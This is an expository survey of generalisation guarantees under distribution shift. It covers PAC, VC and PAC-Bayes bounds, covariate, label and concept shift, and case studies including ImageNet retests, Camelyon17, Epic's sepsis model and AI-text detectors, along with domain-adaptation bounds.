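# Generalisation guarantees for learned decision rules under distribution shift

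## Learning guarantees and the assumption they rest on

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule learned from a limited set of examples will do on new cases. Its main results are generalisation guarantees, which are upper limits on how often the rule will be wrong in future. These limits depend on how often the rule was wrong on the training data, how much data there was, and how many rules the learning algorithm could choose from. The classical guarantees assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, but in practice they often don't. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner is calibrated differently from others and so produces different images, on which software trained on the other scanners' images does badly. Such a change is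 called distribution shift. A large literature studies how far the guarantees still hold after a shift and what extra knowledge would restore them, both for systems that only predict and for systems that act.

A decision rule is a function from what one observes about a case to a prediction or an action. Kouw and Loog's simplest example predicts heart disease if a patient's cholesterol exceeds some threshold. A rule that outputs an action, such as a dose or a steering angle, is called a policy. A policy usually acts many times in a row, and one action can affect the cases that come next, whereas the classical theorems concern single decisions.

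The loss is a number that measures how badly a rule did on one case. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error of a rule, which many authors call "risk", is its expected loss on a stated distribution. With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a mistake. The same rule can have different errors on different populations. Its sample error is the fraction of the training cases it gets wrong, which can be counted directly. The class of rules is the set of candidates from which the learner (the learning algorithm) picks one, such as all thresholds on cholesterol.

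### The bound for a finite class, and its proof

The standard form of guarantee goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Valiant called a class of programs learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every target program in the class and every distribution over the examples. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a program with small error in polynomial time. Valiant used one parameter for both "high probability" and "small error". Later authors split it into δ, the chance that the sample was misleading, and ε, the margin of error, and the guarantee became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

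For a class with a finite number N of rules, the PAC guarantee fits on a line. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training cases, every rule in the class satisfies

|true error − sample error| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) )

With N = 1,000 rules, m = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. A million rules would raise it only to 3.0 points, because N sits inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

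The proof has two steps. Take one rule, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and run it on the m training cases, writing 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. If the cases are independent draws from the training distribution, these m numbers are independent as well, and they all have the same mean, namely the rule's error on the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits how far the average is likely to stray from that mean:

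Pr( |sample error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

With the numbers above, that would give a margin of 1.4 points for a single rule. But the learner searches a thousand rules and picks the one with the best record on the sample, and a few will have good records by luck. The second step accounts for this search with the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that at least one rule in the class deviates by more than ε is therefore at most 2N·exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin above. Since the margin covers all N rules at once, it covers whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method.

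The first step is the one that requires training and deployment to share a distribution. The recorded mistakes average out to the error on the distribution that produced the cases, which can be treated as the rule's error in use only if use produces cases from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog say in nearly these terms that Hoeffding's inequality describes how the sample error deviates from its own true value and has no bearing on the error elsewhere. The union bound does not need this assumption, because it only adds up the failures that the first step controls, which are deviations from the training error.

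### Infinite classes: VC dimension and PAC-Bayes

There are infinitely many thresholds on cholesterol, so for that class N is infinite and the formula above is useless. The way round this is older than Valiant's paper. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved a theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already drafted in July 1966. Their idea was to stop counting rules and count the different ways in which the rules can label a finite set of points. On r distinct cholesterol readings, the infinitely many thresholds produce only r + 1 different labellings, because all that matters is which two neighbouring readings the threshold falls between. Write G(r) for the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on r points, the growth function. Then for any class, once m is at least 2/ε²,

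Pr( some rule's sample error strays from its true error by more than ε ) ≤ 4·G(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that a growth function G(r) either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a polynomial. In the first case, for every size, there is some set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and the bound never becomes useful. In the second case, the exponential factor in the bound shrinks faster than the growth function grows, so the bound approaches zero as m increases.

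The VC dimension marks where the change happens. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1. A threshold can put a single reading on either side, but given two readings it can't call the lower one "disease" and the higher one "healthy". For halfspaces in d dimensions (one side of a line in the plane, one side of a flat surface in space) it is d + 1. In the plane, for example, a line can separate any three points that don't lie in a row in all eight ways, while for any four points some labelling defeats every line. A class with VC dimension v has G(2m) at most (2em/v)^v when 2m ≥ v, so the margin becomes

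√( (8/m) · ( v·ln(2em/v) + ln(4/δ) ) )

This is much weaker than the finite-class bound. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the original theorem gives a margin of 10.7 points for thresholds, and the last formula gives about 72 points for halfspaces in 100 dimensions. Bounds of this kind are even looser for large neural networks, and are often vacuous, meaning they guarantee only that the error rate is at most 100%.

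The proof of the VC bound uses the shared distribution at a different step. Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagine a second sample, of the same size and from the same distribution as the first, and compare the two. Because all the cases come from one distribution, swapping cases between the samples leaves the probabilities unchanged, and counting the possible swaps gives the bound. If the second sample came from a different deployment distribution, swapping could change the probabilities and the proof would fail.

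Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that, under mild technical conditions and computing time aside, a class is learnable in the PAC sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. They also showed that, when some rule in the class is exactly right, a sample size equal to the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8v/ε)·log₂(13/ε) is sufficient. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, that is 1,284 cases for thresholds and about 14,100 for halfspaces in ten dimensions.

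A third family of bounds avoids counting altogether. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a *distribution* over rules, as if one picked a rule at random each time a case came in. Someone fixes a distribution P over the class before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every other distribution Q over the class satisfies

average error under Q ≤ average sample error under Q + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / (2m) )

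Here KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q/P). It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away. This common version of the bound, one of many, holds for losses between 0 and 1 and samples of at least eight cases. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits David McAllester with proving the first PAC-Bayes bounds. If P spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 rules and Q puts all its weight on the one the learner picked, the divergence is ln 1,000 and the margin is 2.8 points, close to the 2.3 from the direct argument for a finite class. The subtitle of *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014), "A Continuous Union Bound", is therefore a fair description. The bound improves on plain counting when Q stays spread out near P, since the divergence may then be small even if the class is huge.

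### What "distribution-free" means

People describe all these bounds as distribution-free because they hold for any distribution, provided the examples are drawn from the same distribution that is used to measure the error. The term is easy to misread as a promise that the bounds still hold if the distribution later changes. Blumer and colleagues explicitly fix one distribution, draw the examples from it, measure the error by it, and only then require that the sample size work for every choice of that distribution.

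Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what "medium build" means for men. The true definition, which the learner doesn't know, is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner sees the weight, height and label of each man in a sample, and outputs the smallest rectangle on the height–weight chart that contains every man labelled "medium". They prove that (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough for error ε with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. For 5% error and 95% confidence, that is 351 men. The learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men who fall between the two. The proof shows that these men probably make up less than 5% of the population that supplied the sample.

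If the tallest "medium" man in the sample stood 5'11½" and someone applies the rule to medium-build men who are all taller, it will misclassify every one of them. The theorem still holds, because it limits the rule's error only on the original population.

### Kinds of shift

How much of a guarantee one can recover after a shift depends on what changed. A case consists of an input x and a label y, and their joint probability factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y). The simple kinds of shift change one factor in a pair and leave the other unchanged. Kouw and Loog give an everyday example of each kind.

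- **Covariate shift** changes how often the inputs occur, p(x), while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. A pollster who asks on the main square whether the city is overpopulated meets mostly people who live in the centre, and they tend to agree. Going door to door would produce a different total, although no resident's opinion has changed.
- **Label shift** (Kouw and Loog call it prior shift) changes how often the labels occur, p(y), while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. A factory adopts a better maintenance policy and has fewer faults, but a faulty machine still gives the readings that faulty machines always gave.
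- **Concept shift** changes p(y|x) itself. A hospital predicts whether flu patients will have complications, and between training and use the staff start counting more things as a complication. The patients are the same, and some of them now have a different correct answer.

The three kinds of shift require different data. Under covariate shift, unlabelled deployment inputs show how the input frequencies have changed, and under label shift it is enough to know the new proportions of the labels. Under concept shift the inputs are distributed as before, so only labelled cases from deployment can reveal the change. Real shifts tend to mix the three, and Kouw and Loog hold that in the general case learning will often be impossible unless the two distributions have some other exploitable relation.

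### A two-group example

Suppose a population has two groups, A and B, such as patients from two hospitals, and a learner has picked a rule from 1,000 candidates using 10,000 training cases. The rule works better on one group than on the other, and the proportions of the two groups differ between training and deployment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training cases | 90% | 10% |
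| Share of deployment cases | 40% | 60% |
| Deployment share ÷ training share | 0.44 | 6 |
| Error of the rule | 2% | 30% |

Nothing changes within either group, so this is a covariate shift if the input includes the group. If it doesn't, two patients with identical inputs may have different chances of disease, and the change of mix can show up as concept shift. The training error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the sample error is also 4.8%, adding the margin of 2.3 points gives a PAC bound of 7.1%. The deployment error is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%.

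The 7.1% ceiling is correct for the training distribution, so neither an unlucky sample nor overfitting explains the 18.8% deployment error. With a million training cases of the same kind, the margin would shrink to 0.23 points, but the deployment error would not change. The training sample did contain some evidence of the problem, since about 300 of the 480 mistakes on it fell on the thousand or so cases from group B. But the bound uses only the total number of mistakes, which doesn't show where they fell.

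To say anything about deployment one has to know something about how the two distributions differ. Two crude inequalities show what such knowledge buys.

The first adds a distance. Write T(z) and D(z) for the probabilities of a case z in training and in deployment, and ℓ(z) for the rule's loss on it, between 0 and 1. The difference between the two errors is the sum over all cases of ℓ(z)·(D(z) − T(z)). The cases that are rarer in deployment can only lower this sum. The others contribute most if the rule gets every one of them wrong, and then the sum equals the total of D(z) − T(z) over the cases that became more common. That total is the total variation distance between the distributions (equivalently, half the sum of the absolute differences). So

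deployment error ≤ training error + total variation distance

In the example, group B gained 50 percentage points of probability and group A lost 50, so the distance is 0.5 and the bound is 4.8% + 50% = 54.8%. The bound is true, but it is higher than the 50% expected error of guessing by coin flip.

The second inequality multiplies. Where training gives a case positive probability, D(z) equals T(z) times the density ratio D(z)/T(z), so the deployment error is the training error with each case's contribution scaled by its ratio. (The same identity is the basis for reweighting the training data.) Replace every ratio by the largest one and the sum can only grow:

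deployment error ≤ largest density ratio × training error

Group B is six times as common in deployment as in training, so the bound is 6 × 4.8% = 28.8%, which is the right order of magnitude. No tighter bound is possible from the training error and the two mixes alone, because a rule with no errors on A and a 48% error rate on B would have exactly this deployment error. A tighter bound would require more information about where the mistakes fall.

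Both figures are calculated from the true training error. Someone who has only the sample error must start from 7.1%, which gives 57.1% by the first route and 42.6% by the second.

Neither inequality always gives the smaller bound. With these mixes, the ratio gives the smaller bound when the training error is below 10%, and the distance gives the smaller bound above that. A more serious weakness of the ratio is that it becomes infinite when deployment contains a kind of case that training never produced, so the second bound gives no guarantee. The first bound still holds, though it may be too large to be useful. Calculating the values 0.5 and 6 also required knowing the deployment mix, which no amount of training data could have supplied.

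### When a mismatch helps

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, December 2025) shows that learners with limited computing time can sometimes do better by training on a distribution other than the deployment distribution. Earlier work had found mismatches that helped particular learning methods, but they might have helped only because the methods were poor. Pérez-Guijarro addresses this by allowing the best polynomial-time learner for each training distribution. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on it.

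The construction starts from a family of Boolean functions on n-bit strings. Each function has a secret n-bit key, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose values are assigned by coin toss. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that good cryptographic functions must be unlearnable in this way. If the test distribution is uniform over all strings, an efficient learner trained on uniformly random strings with their labels can do essentially no better than guessing.

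Pérez-Guijarro alters each function at n special inputs, the strings that encode the numbers 0 to n − 1, so that its value at each one is a bit of the key. Under the uniform distribution this makes no practical difference, because the chance of drawing a special input is n/2^n, about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n is 100. But the problem becomes easy if the training data come only from the special inputs. When n is 100, about 920 random draws include all of them with 99% probability, and the learner can then read the key and compute the function everywhere. The class is therefore efficiently learnable for the uniform test distribution, but not from uniform training data.

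Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example is contrived. He calls an earlier version of the theorem "somewhat artificial" because its training distribution encodes the answer in its probabilities and no efficient procedure could sample from it. The version with special inputs removes that defect but still needs some labelled examples to be vastly more informative than others, and he leaves open whether more natural cases exist. Valiant had also seen the underlying trick, and he ruled out teachers who choose the sequence of examples because they could use the sequence to encode the program.

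The result is consistent with the bounds for identical distributions. The class has at most 2^n functions, so its VC dimension is at most n, and a polynomial number of uniform examples contains enough information to identify a good rule. A learner with unlimited computing time could find that rule by trying every key, but the uniform examples do not provide a way to find it in reasonable time. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies a related idea under the name "positive distribution shift". One of its definitions allows the training distribution to depend on the function to be learned.

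## How classifiers fail when conditions change

Pérez-Guijarro designed a mismatch that helps the learner. On real data, a mismatch usually lowers accuracy, and can do so even when the people collecting the new cases try hard to match them to the old ones.

### A rebuilt test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

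Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test set because its images came from a different distribution than the original images. Sampling error explains about one point of the drop at most, since the new set has 10,000 images. Researchers had also tuned their models against the old test set for almost a decade, but if that had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. They lost slightly less, with the best model dropping 10.7 points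 and AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the comparison, dropping 12.5. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so a small difference in how people filtered the photographs may have been enough to cause the drop.

Later work suggests two causes for the CIFAR-10 drop. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, without any CIFAR-10 training, on both the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets. Their training gave them no advantage on the old images, and the gap between their two scores was smaller but still present. Part of the original drop therefore seems to come from training on one version of the data, and part from new images that are harder for current methods. The new images are apparently no harder for people, who score about the same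 on both sets.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Recht and colleagues were trying to avoid a shift, whereas *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects data sets with shifts that users would meet in practice. In one, a model learns to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and is scored on images from 2016 to 2018, in the region of the world where it does worst. In another, a model identifies animals in camera-trap photographs from new sites, where the angle, lighting and background differ. In a third, Camelyon17, a model judges whether a patch of a microscope image of tissue contains tumour. The test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and scans its slides differently.

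Camelyon17 has the most erratic results of the three. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on it and found that those with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy on slides from the new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data do not determine which of many equally accurate rules the learner will return, and rules that score equally on the ordinary test set can perform differently after a shift. The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training cases, can be enough to determine which rule the learner returns. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance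 Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, cite models trained from different seeds that did about equally well at judging whether one sentence implies another, but varied widely on a second test of the same skill, designed to be one on which shortcuts fail.

In the two-group example from the first section, a rule with a training error of 4.8% has a deployment error of only 2.1% if all its mistakes are on group A, but 28.8%, the ceiling given earlier, if they are all on group B. The PAC bound is 7.1% for every rule with this training error if their sample errors are also equal.

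### A sepsis alarm in use

The Epic Sepsis Model is an example closer to practice than image benchmarks. The medical-software company Epic Systems released this alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, it uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment saves lives.

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the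 chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported.

The difference is partly a concept shift, because the definition of sepsis changed as well as the patients. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, while his team used a different definition of its onset and timing. The Michigan team also left out scores from patients whom the alarm flagged only after a clinician had intervened. This matters because antibiotic orders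 were one of the alarm's inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

The mix of patients also seems to matter. A later study of nine US hospitals found that Epic's sepsis alarm did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations in which the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

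Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
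| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the alarm catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site and roughly matched Epic's internal figures of 0.83 to 0.86. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the model would transfer to a hospital without local data. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm needed a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

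### Detectors of AI-written text

Newer and larger training sets have not solved this problem for text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell human writing from machine writing. On four benchmarks, it came close to or beat the reported results of other researchers' specialised detectors. They then tested it on a kind of text it had not seen.

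Their milder test used MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text, such as Yelp reviews. They trained the detector on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, holding out each kind in turn. The AUC fell only from 0.982 to an average of 0.934. But a teacher or an editor cares about how much machine text the detector catches while flagging few human texts, and that fell much further. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught 80% of machine texts of familiar kinds, but only 59% on average for unseen kinds and 27% in the worst case.

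Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone can reset the threshold for each new kind of text, which requires examples known to be human-written. Out of 5,000 human texts from unseen domains, the detector rated 3,019 as at least 95% likely to be machine-written. A user who kept a threshold of 95% would have wrongly flagged 60% of these texts. Nearly all of the detector's confident mistakes were of this kind, so its confidence did not indicate that it was unreliable on unfamiliar text.

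Detection rates could fall much further on another benchmark. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews at the 1% setting, but only 3.4% of the machine texts in MAGE, little better than random flagging. Some transfers went well, however. The detector trained on MAGE caught 90% of machine texts in an early collection of ChatGPT answers, more than on MAGE itself. A high score on the benchmark used for training did not predict which transfers would work. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but scores on the benchmark left out were still far below those for familiar text.

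### Accuracy on the line

In many image benchmarks, a model's accuracy on the original test set helps predict its accuracy on a shifted one. Recht and colleagues found that the models they tested kept almost the same ranking on the new test sets. A linear fit, 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points, predicted accuracy on the new ImageNet test set well. For the best model it gives 71.8%, and the measured accuracy was 72.2%.

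Miller and colleagues tested how general this is by training more than 3,000 models and plotting the accuracy of each on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. Before plotting, they applied the probit transform to both accuracies. This transform is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and 98% on the satellite images. It accounted for 88% among camera-trap models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch. Old methods such as nearest neighbours often fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size or training time, or giving it less data, moved it along the line.

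Such a line can seem a practical substitute for a guarantee because it gives an estimate of deployment accuracy. The distance bound in the first section only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, and the limit is often too wide to use. If every relevant line slopes upwards, one can also choose the best model for deployment by choosing the best on the ordinary test set, without any labelled deployment cases. Miller and colleagues draw this conclusion on the condition that the pattern holds for the shifts in question.

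That condition is strong. Knowing that the line slopes upwards is enough to pick a model, but estimating the model's error requires the line's position, which has to be found using labelled cases from deployment. Someone who has those cases can test the chosen model on them directly and get an ordinary Hoeffding bound. A line for one shift also does not prove that there will be one for the next.

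Miller and colleagues do prove that a line must appear in one simple setting. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and the inputs for label y are normally distributed around yμ in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. A linear rule with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the normal cumulative curve. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and adds β times a randomly chosen unit vector Δ to the mean. Substituting the new values gives

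Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(training accuracy) + (β/(γσ))·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term gives the linear relationship. The second depends on how far Δ points along θ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so this term is of order 1/√d and nearly vanishes. For instance, with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a rule with 95% accuracy in training would have about 87.5% accuracy in deployment.

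The key assumption is that the shift is unrelated to the rule. If an adversary picks Δ after seeing the rule, or the rule relies on exactly the features that change, the second term can be large. The type of noise also matters. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained 93% of the variation if the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, but only 44% if the noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

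### When the line slopes downwards

In the two-group example, better training accuracy can go with worse deployment accuracy. Suppose the learner switches to a rule that makes no mistakes on group A and errs on 40% of group B. Training error falls from 4.8% to 4.0%, while deployment error rises from 18.8% to 24%. With these group mixes, the two errors move in opposite directions whenever each one-point reduction in A's error raises B's error by between 0.67 and 9 points. Across a set of models, deployment accuracy rises with training accuracy if the models differ mainly in overall quality, because better models improve on both groups, but it falls if they differ mainly in how much accuracy they give up on one group to gain it on the other. The pattern a researcher finds therefore depends on the choice of models as well as on the shift.

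Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies chose models in a way that hid such trade-offs. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. They repeated each retraining with ten new seeds, which produced 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. This trend disappeared when the researchers pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers retrained for ten passes, which is closer to what earlier studies had done. Those classifiers had similar accuracy at the training hospitals and differed mainly in their accuracy at the new one.

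The range of training accuracies was narrow, and some of the trends are visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was much clearer among classifiers that Teney and colleagues had trained to rely on different features, but few practitioners train models like that. Their other experiments are harder to dismiss, since they found inverse patterns in four of five further data sets using well-known training methods. One task was to sort the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories and then do the same for preprints from another period. They say they cannot estimate how common such cases are, but their evidence shows that we can't assume accuracy on the two distributions rises together without checking. It also shows that the reasoning is circular in studies that discard every model with less than the best training-distribution accuracy and then report no trade-off.

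Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way that the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift can become negative. They used a version of the satellite data in which the region was correlated with the correct label, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained over 400 models. Among models that had completely memorised the noisy training set, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker for models that had not memorised all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation also became negative, but only at the higher noise levels.

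Their explanation is that a model needs something to tell a mislabelled case apart from its neighbours, and features irrelevant to the task ("nuisance" features) will serve. Each may get only a small weight, but a shift that moves many of them in the wrong direction adds up. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for linear rules. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and M in size, and let γ now stand for the average push against the rule, weighted by the size of the weights. If σ measures the spread of the shift in each feature and C is the highest score that the rule gives any case, with C at most τγk, then the shift flips a positively classified case with probability at least

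1 − exp( −k·(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

Suppose all the weights are equal, γ is 0.2σ, and C is half of what the theorem allows. With 100 nuisance features, the rule loses at least 39% of the cases it had classified as positive, and with 400 it loses at least 86%. More data can make this worse, because a larger sample contains more wrong labels to memorise if the noise rate stays the same. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger noisy samples raised accuracy on the training distribution and lowered it after the shift. The result concerns shifts that push against the rule's weights, which Miller and colleagues' theorem does not cover. The satellite experiment also used far more noise than most curated data sets would contain. It shows what can reverse the line, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in real data.

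A positive correlation between models' accuracy on the training distribution and on shifted data can also hide negative correlations within subsets of the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several benchmarks and recorded which shifted cases each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for large subsets of those cases on which models with better training-distribution accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

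| Task | What changed | Subset | Share of shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Demographic group | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | Image collection | 800 of 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% |
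| Wild animals | Camera location | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% |
| Objects in pictures | Photographs and paintings to sketches | 250 of 3,929 | 6% |

Only for the X-rays does the selected subset contain more than half of the shifted images. The correlation between training-distribution accuracy and shifted accuracy is 0.86 over all the shifted X-rays, but −0.60 over the selected 77%. Both correlations can hold if the better models gain more than 3.3 points on the remaining X-rays for every point they lose on the selected ones. A hospital that picked its model by training-distribution accuracy would tend to do well on average but badly on about three quarters of the images.

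A search over so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation weakened but remained negative when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified cases had almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. It is less clear what the selected cases have in common. In the X-rays, one category of lung-lining abnormality occurs in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole set, a modest difference for a group that is supposed to be medically distinct. The search also needs the correct label of every shifted case, so a hospital could not use it to find the affected patients before diagnosing them.

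## Error bounds from the distance between training and deployment data

The total variation distance, which gave one of the crude bounds in the first section, counts every difference between the two distributions, even one that affects no rule's output. Suppose the new MRI scanner stamps its serial number in the corner of each image. No deployment image then matches any training image, so the distance is 1, its maximum, although rules that ignore the corner would do as well as before. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proposed counting only differences that affect how often rules in the class disagree. A lot of later work builds on the resulting bound, and *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects more than twenty related bounds.

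### The bound in three steps

Two rules disagree on a case if they give different answers to it. The probability that rules h and g disagree on a training case is dis_T(h, g), and the same probability in deployment is dis_D(h, g). The training and deployment errors of h are err_T(h) and err_D(h). Measuring disagreement requires no labels, because it compares two rules with each other and not with the truth.

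Let h be the rule that the learner picked and g any other rule in the class.

1. Whenever h is wrong on a deployment case, either g is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So err_D(h) ≤ err_D(g) + dis_D(h, g).
2. Let d be the largest difference between dis_D and dis_T for any pair of rules in the class. Then dis_D(h, g) ≤ dis_T(h, g) + d.
3. Whenever h and g disagree on a training case, at least one of them is wrong. So dis_T(h, g) ≤ err_T(h) + err_T(g).

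Chaining the three gives err_D(h) ≤ err_T(h) + d + err_T(g) + err_D(g). This holds for every g, so we may choose the one with the smallest sum of training and deployment error. That smallest sum is the joint error, λ, and the bound becomes

err_D(h) ≤ err_T(h) + d + λ

Steps 1 and 3 are the triangle inequality for disagreement. No step assumes covariate shift. If the correct answers change between training and deployment, the change shows up in λ. The distance is

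d = max over pairs h, g in the class of | Pr_D(h ≠ g) − Pr_T(h ≠ g) |

This distance is the largest difference between the training and deployment probabilities of any set of cases on which two rules in the class disagree. It can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all sets of cases.

The literature has two conventions for this distance. Ben-David and colleagues put a 2 in front of the maximum, call the result the HΔH-divergence, and multiply it by ½ in the bound. Others drop both numbers, as above. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) drops the 2 but keeps the ½, which makes the inequality false in some cases. For example, if h is right on every training case and wrong on every deployment case, and another rule is right on every case in both sets, then d is 1 and λ is 0. The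 correct bound is then 100%, but the misprinted one is 50%.

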